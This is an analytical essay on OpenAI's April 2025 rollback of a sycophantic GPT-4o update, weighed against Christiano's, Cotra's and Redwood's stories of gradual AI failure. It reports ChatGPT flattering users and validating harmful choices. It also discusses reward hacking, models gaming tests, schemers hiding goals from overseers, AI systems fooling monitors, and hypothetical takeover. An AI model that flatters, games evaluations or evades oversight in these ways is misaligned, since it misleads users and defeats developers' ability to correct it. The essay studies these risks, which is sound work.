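# Does the quick correction of AI sycophancy count against stories of gradual AI failure?

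## The April 2025 ChatGPT update and how it was withdrawn

Gradual-failure stories describe AI catastrophes in which people gradually lose control as AI systems optimise what people can measure instead of what they want. The AI researcher Paul Christiano wrote the best-known one. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users. Users noticed within days, and OpenAI withdrew the update. This quick correction may count against the stories, or it may show only that people catch the obvious cases.

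Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to tell people what pleases them at the expense of what is true or good for them. Researchers often use the word more narrowly. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, cites a Stanford University paper that defines it as giving up truthfulness to agree with the user. The wider sense fits the April episode better, because ChatGPT often praised plans or moods rather than factual claims. Sycophancy is one form of approval-seeking, which is any behaviour shaped to win good ratings from users, graders or tests, whether or not the work deserves them.

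When the complaints came, OpenAI did not have to work out whether flattery was a fault, because it already had a written rule against sycophancy. The 11 April edition of the Model Spec, the public document that sets out how OpenAI's models should behave, contains a section headed "Don't be sycophantic" (OpenAI, 2025). Under that rule, the facts in an answer should not change with the way a user phrases the question, and a user who asks for criticism of their work should get some.

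### How ratings shape a chatbot

A chatbot such as ChatGPT starts as a base model, a program that has learned to continue text. Engineers first train it further on good answers written by people or other models, then use reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that in this stage engineers give the model a prompt, score the responses it writes, and adjust the model so that high-scoring responses become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The score is called the reward signal. OpenAI uses several reward signals at once, for correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with its Model Spec and whether users like the answer, and the weight on each one affects how the finished model behaves.

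When the scores are based on people's judgements, researchers call the method reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Usually, raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second model learns to predict their picks, and its predictions serve as the reward signal, because no staff of raters could read everything the chatbot writes in training. Users provide a cheaper form of feedback when they click thumbs-up or thumbs-down under a reply.

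Each of these scores is a proxy, or measurable stand-in, for what OpenAI wants, which is an answer that helps the person who asked. A thumbs-up is worth collecting because it often goes with a helpful answer, but people also click it for an answer they merely enjoyed, and the score counts both clicks the same way.

### From rollout to rollback

The update changed GPT‑4o, ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI rolled it out from Thursday 24 April to Friday 25 April. Over the weekend, users posted many screenshots of its replies on social media. One user had told ChatGPT, in a joke version of the trolley problem, that they had sacrificed three cows and two cats to save a toaster. According to CNN (2025), the chatbot answered that the choice was not wrong, "just revealing". Another user said they had stopped taking their medication and begun a spiritual awakening, and ChatGPT replied, "I am so proud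 of you." A third asked about a business that would sell "shit on a stick". The developer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) reproduced the answer, in which ChatGPT called the idea genius and praised the planned "Personalized Piles". The user said ChatGPT had told them to put $30,000 into the venture.

These examples come from users' screenshots and recollections, and Gerken's *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled* reports that OpenAI declined to comment on the medication case when the BBC asked. Some of the prompts, such as the one about trading cows for a toaster, were written to see whether the chatbot would object to anything. Still, OpenAI did not dispute the general picture. It said the updated model went beyond flattery to "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions", and acknowledged that this raised safety concerns, including for mental health.

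By Sunday 27 April OpenAI's staff had concluded that the model was not behaving as they wanted. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before every conversation. *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (Willison, 2025) compares the old and new versions, which a hacker had extracted. The new prompt replaced an instruction to match the user's "vibe" with a warning against "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". OpenAI later confirmed that the "vibe" line was not the cause and that the new prompt was a stopgap. For a day or so the old prompt had seemed to be the whole explanation, because Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI model designer, had posted that the company launched with a system message that had unintended effects.

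On Monday 28 April, OpenAI began the proper remedy by restoring the previous version of GPT‑4o. The rollback took about 24 hours, and OpenAI switched free users over before paying ones. The company had first used a new prompt to suppress the flattery and then replaced the faulty model with an older one, but neither step trained the flattery out of the faulty model. OpenAI could roll back the update because it controlled which model answered ChatGPT's users and still had the earlier version.

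The rollback began three days after the rollout ended, but the flattery may have started earlier. Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT's 'Annoying' Personality Is About to Change, According to CEO Sam Altman* reproduces an X post from a week before the update that called ChatGPT "suddenly the biggest suckup". On 22 April, two days before the rollout, *ChatGPT's Flattery Problem* (Crouse, 2025) described Reddit threads with thousands of upvotes making the same complaint and traced the problem to an update of 27 March. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised a fix, he blamed "the last couple of" updates. If the flattery began with the 27 March update, the detection delay (the time between the start of a behaviour and its recognition by someone able to correct it) may have been closer to a month than to two days. The version OpenAI restored was also from late March.

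### The cause, on OpenAI's account

Within a day of the rollback, OpenAI published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, in which it conceded that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". According to its longer post of 2 May, the April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of user feedback, of the chatbot's memory of past conversations, and of fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the clicks probably made sycophancy worse because users sometimes favour the more agreeable answer. Memory also seemed to increase sycophancy in some cases, though the company had no evidence that it did so broadly.

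An invented example shows how an extra signal can do this while the old one stays unchanged. Suppose the primary signal gives an honest answer 6 points and a flattering one 4, while the thumbs signal gives the honest answer 5 and the flattering one 9. With weights of 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.2 on the thumbs signal, the honest answer scores 5.8 and the flattering one 5.0, so training favours honesty. If the weight on the thumbs signal rises to 0.4 and the primary signal's falls to 0.6, the scores become 5.6 and 6.0, and training favours flattery. The switch comes at a thumbs weight of one third. Below that, the honest answer still ranks first, which is one way a change can pass when engineers test it alone but fail when combined with others that also reduce the primary signal's weight.

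OpenAI did not disclose how much weight it gave each training signal. It called its explanation an early assessment and offered no comparison with a model trained without the thumbs signal, so outsiders have to take the diagnosis largely on trust. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, offers some support. It reports that the teams that examined the update found they had put too much weight on the exchanges users liked. Because this account also comes from inside OpenAI, it makes the diagnosis somewhat more credible but does not independently confirm it.

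### What the checks before release showed

The update had gone through OpenAI's normal review. OpenAI first ran offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions on mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. The company treats them as a proxy for how useful the model will be to users. The results generally looked good, including those on behaviour. Safety evaluations can stop a launch, but OpenAI aimed them mostly at harm that malicious users might do with the model's help and at high-stakes questions on subjects such as suicide and health. They were not aimed mainly at cases where a chatbot tells a well-meaning user that a bad idea is brilliant.

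OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. The company had discussed the risk in GPT‑4o "for a while" and was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but none of that work was far enough along to hold up a release. Sycophancy was already a known problem, so novelty hardly explains the missing test. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that Anthropic, a competitor, had built an evaluation for it in 2022. OpenAI's own rule against sycophancy was also in force.

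OpenAI then ran an A/B test, in which a company gives a small share of its users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. The test users liked the new model. Hill and Valentino-DeVries add that engineers had narrowed many candidates down to a handful. Four employees told them that users preferred the responses of the winner, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The thumbs ratings were used in both training and testing, and a model trained to earn high ratings will tend to do well on a test that counts them.

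Test users liked the update that the public then mocked. Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, guessed that a flattering answer wins a side-by-side comparison but becomes unbearable when every answer flatters (quoted in Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT’s ‘annoying’ new personality*). That is plausible, and it fits OpenAI's remark about short-term feedback. A less comfortable possibility is that the average user still liked the model and a vocal minority complained. Joanne Jang, OpenAI's head of model behaviour, acknowledged in a Reddit Q&A that some users had liked the personality being removed, according to VentureBeat (2025). OpenAI published no figures that would show which explanation is right.

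Only the least formal check picked up a problem. Before each launch, experienced staff spend time talking with the model, which the company informally calls a "vibe check", and some of them reported that the new model felt slightly off. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during this hands-on testing, and that some testers were more worried about a change in tone and style. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries were told that the Model Behavior team found HH too eager to validate the user with over-the-top language and, according to three employees, opened a channel on the company's messaging system to discuss sycophancy by name. The accounts could both be literally true if that discussion took place outside the hands-on testing. If the newspaper's account is right, people inside OpenAI had recognised the fault before release, and the failure lay in what the company did with their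 judgement.

Both accounts say that OpenAI's managers had good numbers for the update and launched it even though a few experts were uneasy. The company has since described the decision as "the wrong call".

### What OpenAI promised to change

The two posts contain a long list of commitments. Those that bear on how the company trains, tests and releases its models are these:

- change how it collects and uses feedback, so that users' long-term satisfaction counts for much more;
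- refine its training techniques and system prompts "to explicitly steer the model away from sycophancy";
- add sycophancy evaluations to the release process, and improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests more generally;
- treat hallucination (the confident invention of facts), deception, unreliability and faults of personality as grounds to block a launch, even where the evidence is only a proxy or a tester's impression and the A/B test looks good;
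- give spot checks and hands-on testing more weight in the final decision;
- in some cases, let volunteers try a model in an "alpha" phase before launch;
- announce even small updates, with their known limitations.

OpenAI also said it would let users choose among several default personalities. This is a different kind of remedy, because a user who likes flattery could presumably choose more of it.

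Most of the list concerns catching sycophancy before release. The exceptions are the commitments on feedback and training techniques, in which the company promises to change what the model learns. Outsiders could check little of this. Three months later, Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), whose authors include former chief technologists of two American consumer-protection agencies, noted that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for independent verification.

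People who doubt the stories of gradual AI failure emphasise that ordinary users, with only a chat window, noticed sycophancy that a well-funded laboratory's tests had missed, and that the laboratory withdrew the update within days. Those who take the stories seriously focus on the Thursday of the rollout, when the company's main measurements favoured the worse model and its managers believed those measurements.

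## What gradual-failure stories say about early, visible failures

Christiano and the writers who followed him expected that, in the early years, people would generally notice and correct failures like ChatGPT's sycophancy, so OpenAI's rollback doesn't contradict their gradual-failure stories. The failures they feared come later, when AI systems do far more of the world's work than a chatbot did in 2025.

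### Getting what we can measure

Christiano published *What failure looks like* in 2019 to replace a picture of AI catastrophe he thought unlikely, in which a powerful, malicious system surprises its makers and quickly overpowers everyone. Both parts of his alternative apply only if researchers fail to solve what he calls intent alignment, roughly the problem of building AI systems that try to do what their operators want. In the comments, he said his median expectation was that people would solve it well enough to avoid catastrophe.

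Part I starts from the limits of trial and error. It can find ways to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but not ways to help him work out whether he *should*, because no quick measurement shows whether the help succeeded. Similarly, it is easier to raise reported life satisfaction than to improve people's lives, and easier to cut reported crime than actual crime. Machine learning widens this gap because it can search a huge number of strategies for the ones that improve the measured figure. The thumbs-up count in the April update was one such figure.

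Society then comes to rely on proxies that drift away from what people wanted. Companies pursuing profit end up manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Police forces trying to reduce complaints and make people say they feel safe end up hiding failures and silencing complainants.

In the passage most relevant to ChatGPT, Christiano expects people to cope with such problems "for a while". They will notice what has gone wrong, choose better proxies, and add makeshift rules against manipulation and abuse. OpenAI's response fits that description closely. Users recognised the flattery, and the company withdrew the update and promised to change how it uses feedback. A reader of Part I would have been more surprised if OpenAI had failed to remove the flattery.

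Christiano thinks this kind of repair eventually stops working. As the world grows more complex, finding and fixing bad proxies becomes too hard for unaided people, so repair comes to depend on trial and error. Repair is then also directed at some easily measured target, perhaps over a longer period, and has the same flaw it is meant to fix. Large attempts at reform eventually meet resistance from millions of systems that pursue simple goals. Christiano expects no moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. He expects many people to feel vaguely uneasy, and some states to slow down and fall behind economically and militarily. Educated people still disagree in good faith, because for a while people really are getting richer.

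The later talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* gives simple reasons why people would stop understanding what is happening: there will be many AI systems, they will think very quickly, and they will have seen far more data about their own field than any human has. One commenter on the 2019 post replied that people could use the same systems to improve human reasoning, and expected society to solve the problems of Part I by default. The disagreement is about whether AI help can improve people's understanding as fast as AI work makes the world harder to understand. Nobody needed help to see what was wrong with ChatGPT calling "shit on a stick" a genius idea, so that episode provides little evidence on this question.

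In both parts, AI systems gain control of humanity's future, though Part I is easy to misread as a story about chatbots and recommendation feeds. According to *The AI systems in part I of the story are NOT “narrow” or “non-agentic”*, many readers took it to describe a takeover by limited systems that do not act as agents, which Christiano never intended. GPT‑4o mostly answered messages, so it is at best a distant forerunner of the systems in the story.

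### Systems that seek influence

Part II is about systems that seek power. Training tries out many policies, or ways of behaving, and keeps the ones that score well. Christiano worries that some of these policies will seek influence. They would score well too, because doing the job is a good way for a system to gain influence. He says he does not know how often training would produce such policies, but he worries because a wide variety of goals could lead to influence-seeking, whereas the intended goal is a narrow target. He takes some comfort in how gradually training changes policies, since it may arrive at roughly the right behaviour before any system is sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence.

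In Christiano's story, influence-seeking systems at first provide useful services and look innocuous. Occasionally one fails badly: an automated company takes the money and runs, or an automated police force starts seizing resources and resists being shut down. People generally understand the danger but don't know how large it is, and precautions are expensive, so they may do little until they get a clear warning. A society that is good at stopping small failures early may never see a medium-sized one that would serve as that warning. The next failure could then be a crisis, such as a war or a serious cyberattack, in which many automated systems fail together and nobody can regain control.

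That remark fits the OpenAI case only loosely. Christiano wrote "may", and he was discussing systems that seek power, whereas flattery for the sake of clicks belongs to Part I. He does say that no clean line separates a proxy that breaks down from a system that was never pursuing the proxy. Still, the remark depends on small repairs depriving people of evidence that would have alarmed them. OpenAI published two explanations and the press covered the affair widely, so in this case the small failure was itself a warning, whatever people did about it.

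Christiano was more specific about timing in the comments. In his median future among those where people fail, they still avoid the most overt failures, such as AI systems tampering with sensors or killing people, for a long time. He argued that most routes to tampering pass through stages with hints that a weaker AI could recognise and penalise, and added, "Eventually this will break down, but it seems quite late."

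### The adviser, the auditors and the war game

In 2021 Christiano wrote a second, more concrete story, in which machine learning runs factories, shipping and construction, invests people's savings, and designs drones. People can no longer follow the details, so they judge the systems by results, and some of the systems cheat.

In one example, an AI financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme. Regulators eventually shut the fund down, but people with bad AI advisers lose a lot of money. The remedy is to stop training advisers on the account balance alone and to add a large negative reward for gains that turn out to be fraudulent. In another, a factory colludes with the auditors who value its output and produces an excellent quarterly report with no revenue behind it. From then on, developers train on the corrected figures and add a heavy penalty. In a war game, drones let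 the enemy take a city as long as they can corrupt its outgoing communications so that everything looks fine. Their owners then start checking satellites and other indicators as well.

Christiano stresses that these problems are not hard to fix, and the fixes work. An adviser that loses reward for fraud has enough examples to learn from, and it plans to avoid anything that people will later recognise as fraud. People keep making their measurements harder to fool by auditing the auditors, putting cameras in the auditors' offices and backing up each camera with a hundred others. When drones threaten to steal and kidnap, new rules make it easier to trace an attack to someone who is liable for it, and cities become fairly safe again. Everyone now knows that a sloppily trained system will betray its owner at once, so nobody deploys one. OpenAI presented its response to sycophancy in 2025 as a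 quick correction followed by a new check to stop the failure recurring. In the first half of Christiano's story, people normally deal with crude failures in the same way.

Meanwhile people understand less and less. Automated factories mostly make parts for other automated factories, using designs that humans can verify only by experiment. Chief executives get their talking points from AI assistants. People could still shut these systems down, but a country that did so alone would become militarily irrelevant. People train AI watchdogs to tell them what to worry about, but these eventually become useless. Ordinary AI auditors report that all is well, while more sceptical ones always report a problem that they cannot demonstrate in a way humans understand.

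Finally the monitoring, which people had built to make sure that nobody ever reported trouble, breaks down without any report of it. Machines destroy sensors too quickly for anyone to detect, seize the data centres and replace the training data with permanent good news. They stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene.

Christiano did not offer this story as his forecast. In it, alignment is somewhat harder than he expects, society handles AI more competently and the outcome is worse. He put the story at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each, but gave no probability for it as a whole. He was especially doubtful that society would be so competent. In a likely alternative, he thought, everything is a mess much earlier, with AI systems committing widespread fraud while the processes for correcting them break down. He therefore has a story for a society that corrects its AI systems well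 as well as for one that corrects them badly.

### How a long clean record can end abruptly

In *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, describes the mechanism in general terms. ARC considers an AI system that chooses actions by predicting what its sensors will show. If tampering with the sensors is easier than achieving the goal, people may inadvertently build a system that tampers. They can respond by repeatedly improving and hardening their measurements, but ARC warns that this can lead to systems that work well for a long time before abruptly disempowering humanity.

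Some invented figures show why the change would be abrupt. Suppose that doing a job honestly costs a system 10 units of effort, and that fooling one monitor costs 4. Against two monitors, cheating costs 8 and pays. Against three it costs 12, so the system does the job. Now suppose that a more capable successor can do the same job for 8 units and fool a monitor for 2. Fooling all three costs 6, and cheating pays again until people install a fifth monitor. In general, honesty is the cheaper course while

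*n* × *t* > *h*,

where *n* is the number of monitors, *t* the cost of fooling one of them and *h* the cost of honest work. The monitors show good results whether the system does the job or fools them all, so years of good readings do not reveal how close the two costs have come.

The example depends on deception getting easier faster than honest work does, and on defenders who don't adapt, but neither has to be true. ARC notes that defenders can deploy many redundant sensors, have AI systems help find the weak points, and treat anything avoidably odd in the records as suspicious. ARC calls it "kind of insane" to imagine a human rebellion in the modern world that succeeded and left no trace. But a successful AI rebellion could erase the evidence afterwards. ARC is also uneasy about any world in which the most capable systems would tamper if they could and only the balance of physical power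 prevents them, because one mistaken assumption or outside shock might upset that balance.

ChatGPT's flattery involved no tampering, since the users' clicks were genuine. OpenAI promised to add a sycophancy evaluation, which is a first round of hardening against a problem that people could still see for themselves.

### Sycophants and schemers

In *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* (2021), Ajeya Cotra compares people who train a very capable AI model to an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it. The child sees no résumés and can judge the applicants only by how they perform. Some are saints, who genuinely want to help. Others are sycophants, who will do whatever makes the child happy in the short term, or schemers, who want the company for their own purposes. Any of them might perform well. Cotra argues that people training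 a model face the same problem because they mostly have to judge it by its outward behaviour.

Cotra's "sycophant" is a model that single-mindedly pursues human approval, so the word covers much more than flattery. One example is a biotechnology model that secretly releases pathogens because it can then produce the countermeasures very quickly. A "schemer" has some other goal and uses approval as a means to it. Cotra describes a drug-design model that develops a drive to understand physics and chemistry during training. Once it can work out that it is in training, it behaves exactly as a saint would, so that its developers leave the drive alone, and it stops when humans can no longer control it. A schemer therefore needs to keep everything looking good only while people can still control it, whereas a sycophant has to do so indefinitely.

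Cotra expects people to notice some of the sycophants' misdeeds after the fact and to give those misdeeds very low approval in further training. She is unsure whether this would turn the models into saints or whether they would "just learn to cover their tracks better". If they hid their misdeeds well enough, she does not see how anyone could tell the difference. The April rollback cannot show which outcome retraining produces, because OpenAI replaced the flattering model with an older one instead of retraining it. Only the company's later training against sycophancy could show that.

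Cotra also describes a disagreement over whether people can solve such problems as they come up. Optimists expect many chances to experiment on nearer and easier problems, with solutions that scale up to powerful models. Pessimists expect very few chances to practise on the hardest problems, such as deliberate deception, and perhaps only a couple of years between the first models that truly scheme and models powerful enough to decide humanity's future. She gave the pessimists' view significant weight but called her own view fairly unstable. ChatGPT's flattery is a good example of the nearer and easier problems the optimists had in mind.

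A year later, Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* came closest to predicting the rollback. She thought that training on human feedback, together with obvious safety measures, would probably solve the everyday problems that stop a company from selling a model, such as promoting addictive behaviour, extremism or self-harm. She expected companies to fix these problems without addressing the risk of an AI takeover.

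### Fitness-seekers

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has since tied this line of thought more closely to what current models do. Its *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) uses the term fitness-seeking for a family of motivations centred on performing well in training and evaluations. *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), also from Redwood, presents Cotra's sycophant as a familiar example of a reward-seeker, a kind of fitness-seeker that aims for a high score on the current task. Another kind, the influence-seeker, aims to be the model that the developer deploys, even if that means giving up reward. Both posts came out after the ChatGPT episode, so Redwood gets no credit for expecting early failures to be visible. Christiano and Cotra get some credit, though predicting that people would notice a few early failures was never bold.

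Redwood expects developers to notice most fitness-seekers at first. A model that aims only at its current task has no reason to wait for a better opportunity, and it may not care whether someone catches it later. Redwood points to current models that write the expected test answers into their code, train on the test set or downplay problems in their work. It also proposes "honest tests", in which developers truthfully offer a model control over its own training inside an isolated container. In theory, a reward-seeker that believed the offer would reveal itself by setting its reward to the maximum, while an influence-seeker would try to hide its motives.

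Developers who notice the misbehaviour may carry on anyway. It might never be incriminating enough to make them stop and work out how to avoid it. People may get used to it as it slowly worsens, and some of it looks much like ordinary obedience. In a race, developers face what Redwood Research calls a "triple bind": they can deploy a visibly misaligned model, train harder against the warning signs and risk merely hiding them, or lose the race. Redwood also allows for a better outcome, in which the visible misbehaviour gives developers the evidence they need to justify a pause or more expensive safety work. OpenAI's conduct in April 2025 fits both possibilities, since the company overrode its testers' unease but gave way to public complaints.

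In the near term, Redwood Research worries most about "Potemkin work", which looks good wherever someone might check it but is poor where nobody can. Capabilities researchers can run an experiment and see whether the benchmark score goes up, but safety research and strategy offer few such checks. If AI systems do both kinds of work, capabilities could advance quickly while the safety research is poor, and developers would enter the most dangerous period with false confidence. *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe* gives an example in which AI systems write up new algorithms with faked data, and people use the algorithms for some time before unexpected behaviour makes them investigate.

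Redwood concedes that AI systems might do poor work on hard-to-check tasks simply because training gave them little feedback there. It also calls its analysis speculative and says much of it may be wrong. Any user could see that ChatGPT was gushing, but ordinary users will be little help in finding Potemkin work if it becomes common, because very few people could tell that a polished safety study was worthless.

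### The predictions side by side

All these writers expect people to catch some crude failures early. They give different reasons why that stops being enough, and none says when it will. They do not list the observations their accounts rule out, so the last column is an inference from the texts.

| Account | Early on | Later | What turns one into the other | What it would rule out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
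| *What failure looks like*, Part I | People recognise bad proxies and improve them | People can no longer steer society, and never agree on when things went wrong | The world becomes too complex for human reasoning, and repair relies on proxies too | People still find and mend bad proxies by their own judgement after AI systems have taken over most of the work |
| *What failure looks like*, Part II | Most systems look useful and harmless; a few fail badly | Many systems fail together in a crisis, and nobody can regain control | Systems outthink the people and tools that check them, while society depends on them more | Inspectors reliably remove influence-seeking from systems more capable than themselves |
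| Christiano's 2021 story | Systems commit fraud and fake reports; the fixes are easy | The monitoring fails and no report records it | AI systems change the world faster than people can think of better checks | A great disaster that the monitoring predicts or records in time for people to stop it, yet nobody does |
| Cotra on sycophants and schemers | People notice some misdeeds afterwards and penalise them | Models that do not share human values make the most important decisions | Models get better at gaming evaluations than people are at designing them | Penalties for the cheating that people catch reliably make models honest where nobody can check |
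| Redwood Research on fitness-seekers | Developers notice misbehaviour but may not find it alarming enough to stop | Safety work is hollow, and AI systems may eventually take control | Developers race, get used to the warning signs and rely on work they cannot verify | Models that game their tests do equally sound work where nobody can check it |

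## The optimists' case that flattery was seen and fixed

Every account in that table allows for people catching some crude failures early, so optimists gain little by pointing out that people caught one. They need to show that the April rollback came from a process that will keep working as AI systems become more capable. At its strongest, their argument runs like this:

1. People lose control by degrees only if errors build up, either because nobody notices them or because nobody corrects them.
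2. Sycophancy is the plainest real case so far of approval-seeking, the kind of error behind many of the gradual-failure stories.
3. Ordinary users recognised it within days, although the developer's own metrics had passed the model.
4. Reversing it was cheap, and the public reaction gave OpenAI a reason to do it quickly.
5. The developer then promised new checks for the fault it had missed.
6. So the loop of noticing, correcting and adding checks works, and developers get better at it with practice.

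Nobody seems to have defended the whole argument in print. People have defended parts of it, mostly while discussing something else, and some of them would reject the conclusion. Christiano could accept the first five steps, since his own story includes a long period in which people notice bad proxies and improve them, but he would dispute the sixth. The second premise needs some care, since sycophancy may be the clearest case partly because it is so easy to see.

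### Reactions to the rollback

*Sycophancy and the art of the model* (Lambert, 2025) comes closest to the optimists' view of the episode itself. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about how companies train language models, says the episode lasted about three and a half days and thinks OpenAI handled the response very well. He thinks the flattery was a simple error in training and evaluation, though some respected people he knows suspected that OpenAI had intended it and retreated only when the public objected. A company like OpenAI checks something like hundreds of signals before a release and still has very incomplete information, so he finds it impressive, in some ways, that such errors don't happen more often.

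Lambert is much less hopeful about the underlying problem. He calls preference tuning, the training that fits a model to people's likes and dislikes, one of the unsolvable problems of chatbots, and he expects that RLHF "will never fully be solved". He thinks reinforcement learning with several rewards always optimizes the simplest one, and that OpenAI had made its training more complicated faster than it had improved its evaluations. The optimists' argument can still hold, because even if the repairs never end, errors won't build up as long as people fix them faster than new ones appear. But if the problem is never fully solved, one good repair in 2025 is little evidence about which happens faster.

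Some users noticed the flattery while it was still mild, before the April update made it absurd, which supports the optimists' case. The first rigorous warning that The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter about AI, came across was from an anonymous X account called Near. Many others made the same complaint over the next ten days, and complaints rose steeply after the update. But Altman publicly acknowledged the problem only after that rise, which suggests that a few perceptive users were not enough to prompt him to do so.

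The fifth premise rests on OpenAI's promises. Willison (2025) found the company's first explanation "relatively thin" but was delighted with the second, which reminded him of a good outage post-mortem. Engineers write post-mortems after a service fails to help themselves and others avoid the same failure, and an optimist can reasonably see this practice as a sign of a maturing industry. Georgetown Law gives reason for caution by noting that OpenAI had already promised "rigorous measurement" in its public safety commitments, yet released the update without a test for sycophancy.

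The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, called OpenAI's disclosures and changes "far better than nothing" but thought the company had drawn too narrow a lesson. It promised a test for sycophancy, but he thought its real weakness was testing for particular faults rather than for worrying behaviour in general. He wanted a test for everything in the Model Spec that a model might plausibly get wrong. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher whom he quotes, also hoped OpenAI would test for all its goals. Mowshowitz also wanted the experienced testers to have a veto, so that anyone who wanted to launch over their objections would first have to persuade them. He noted that OpenAI had not promised to stop using thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a reward.

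OpenAI's promise to let testers' impressions block a launch comes fairly close to that veto. It probably supports the optimists' case more than the new sycophancy test does, because a tester who feels that something is off can catch a fault nobody has named yet, while the test catches only a known one. To improve with practice, developers have to learn from one kind of failure how to catch others.

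### Plans built on correction

Sam Bowman, a safety researcher at Anthropic, has proposed making correction the main strategy for early artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means systems about as capable as human experts in at least some important fields. In *Putting up Bumpers*, he compares the safeguards in his plan to the bumpers that keep a child's bowling ball out of the gutter. Developers may not know how to aim well, but with enough safeguards they can still hit some pins.

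Under this plan, developers fine-tune a base model and audit it several times during training, using many methods in parallel. With some methods they inspect the model's internal workings, and with others they try to draw out behaviour that it does not show in its usual role as an assistant. If an audit finds a warning sign, the developers look for an approximate cause by reading training logs, inspecting the training data or comparing versions saved at different stages. They then rewind the training as far as necessary and change it. They repeat this until the audits stop finding warning signs, or until they have failed so often in the same way that they need another plan. After release they keep monitoring the system, and if they find a serious warning sign, they go back to looking for the cause.

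Anthropic had already found signs of reward hacking on programming tasks when it evaluated partly trained versions of Claude 3.7. In reward hacking, a model earns its score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. Anthropic adjusted the training, which reduced the problem but did not remove it.

Bowman's plan treats audits before release as the primary bumpers and monitoring afterwards as the secondary ones. OpenAI's safeguards in April 2025 worked after release but were weak before it, where the plan relies on them most.

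An example with invented numbers shows why he wants half a dozen largely independent safeguards. Suppose each check misses a misaligned model 30% of the time, independently of the others. Two checks will both miss it 9% of the time, but six will all miss it only 0.07% of the time. If the developers retrain the model five times and every version is misaligned, the chance that at least one version gets past all the checks is about 38% with two checks and 0.4% with six. Even with six, that chance rises to about 7% after a hundred attempts.

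The independence of checks matters at least as much as their number. The April update did well in both OpenAI's offline evaluations and its A/B test, but neither could measure sycophancy properly, so the second good result added little to the first. The testers judged the model differently, and their doubts provided information that was missing from the other results.

Bowman also acknowledges that every time developers catch a fault, retrain and test again, they apply some selection pressure against their own tests, so the model that finally passes may be one that happens to evade them. He thinks developers with an excellent set of bumpers might repeat this loop thousands of times without weakening the tests much, but with only two or three bumpers, an unlucky developer could fail after a handful of repetitions. This complicates the claim that the correcting loop improves with practice,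 since each repetition teaches developers something but also makes their tests less reliable.

Bowman also limits the plan to systems that are not far beyond human experts. A system much better than people at reasoning about AI safety might find ways past the bumpers that no human tester could have anticipated. By then, he hopes, AI systems at the level of human experts will be doing much of the safety research. He therefore supports a version of the optimists' argument only for systems up to roughly human level, and he says he is not certain even of that.

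The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published their essay *AI as Normal Technology* in April 2025, shortly before the update, so they were not commenting on it. They argue that policy should aim at resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage and adapt when AI fails in unpredicted ways. They expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new methods slowly. If they are right about the pace, people outside the AI companies, including regulators, courts and customers, will have time to correct many failures like ChatGPT's. In Christiano's 2021 story, AI systems run factories and military equipment faster than people can follow, so much of the disagreement is about how quickly people will hand work over to AI.

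### The continuity argument

Optimists also need a reason to think lessons from weak systems will apply to strong ones. The clearest recent argument about this came from a dispute over a different kind of catastrophe. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that anyone who builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods will cause human extinction, and that humanity gets only one attempt at the real problem. In her review of the book, *More Was Possible*, Clara Collier objected that this makes sense only if the dangerous system differs radically from the ones before it. If progress is continuous, even if fairly fast, people should get more than one attempt.

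Sycophancy was one of her examples. Chatbots flatter people into dependency because flattery increases engagement, which makes the product more profitable. That reason is easy to understand, unlike the alien values that Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI systems to develop. She also mentioned Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that tried to break up a journalist's marriage in 2023. When she wrote, ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users, and open hostility like Sydney's had become extremely rare. But she agreed that nobody should expect techniques that worked on a relatively small model from 2023 to scale to more capable and autonomous systems.

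Collier sharpened her argument in the comments on *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a reply to her review. The book she reviewed describes a fictional AI, Sable, that escapes from its developer. Collier asked why, if Sable's abilities are "simply a more intense version" of behaviour seen in existing models, lessons from those models should be useless for containing it. Applied to ChatGPT, her reasoning suggests that if later approval-seeking is a stronger form of the flattery of April 2025, research on that flattery should help people deal with it.

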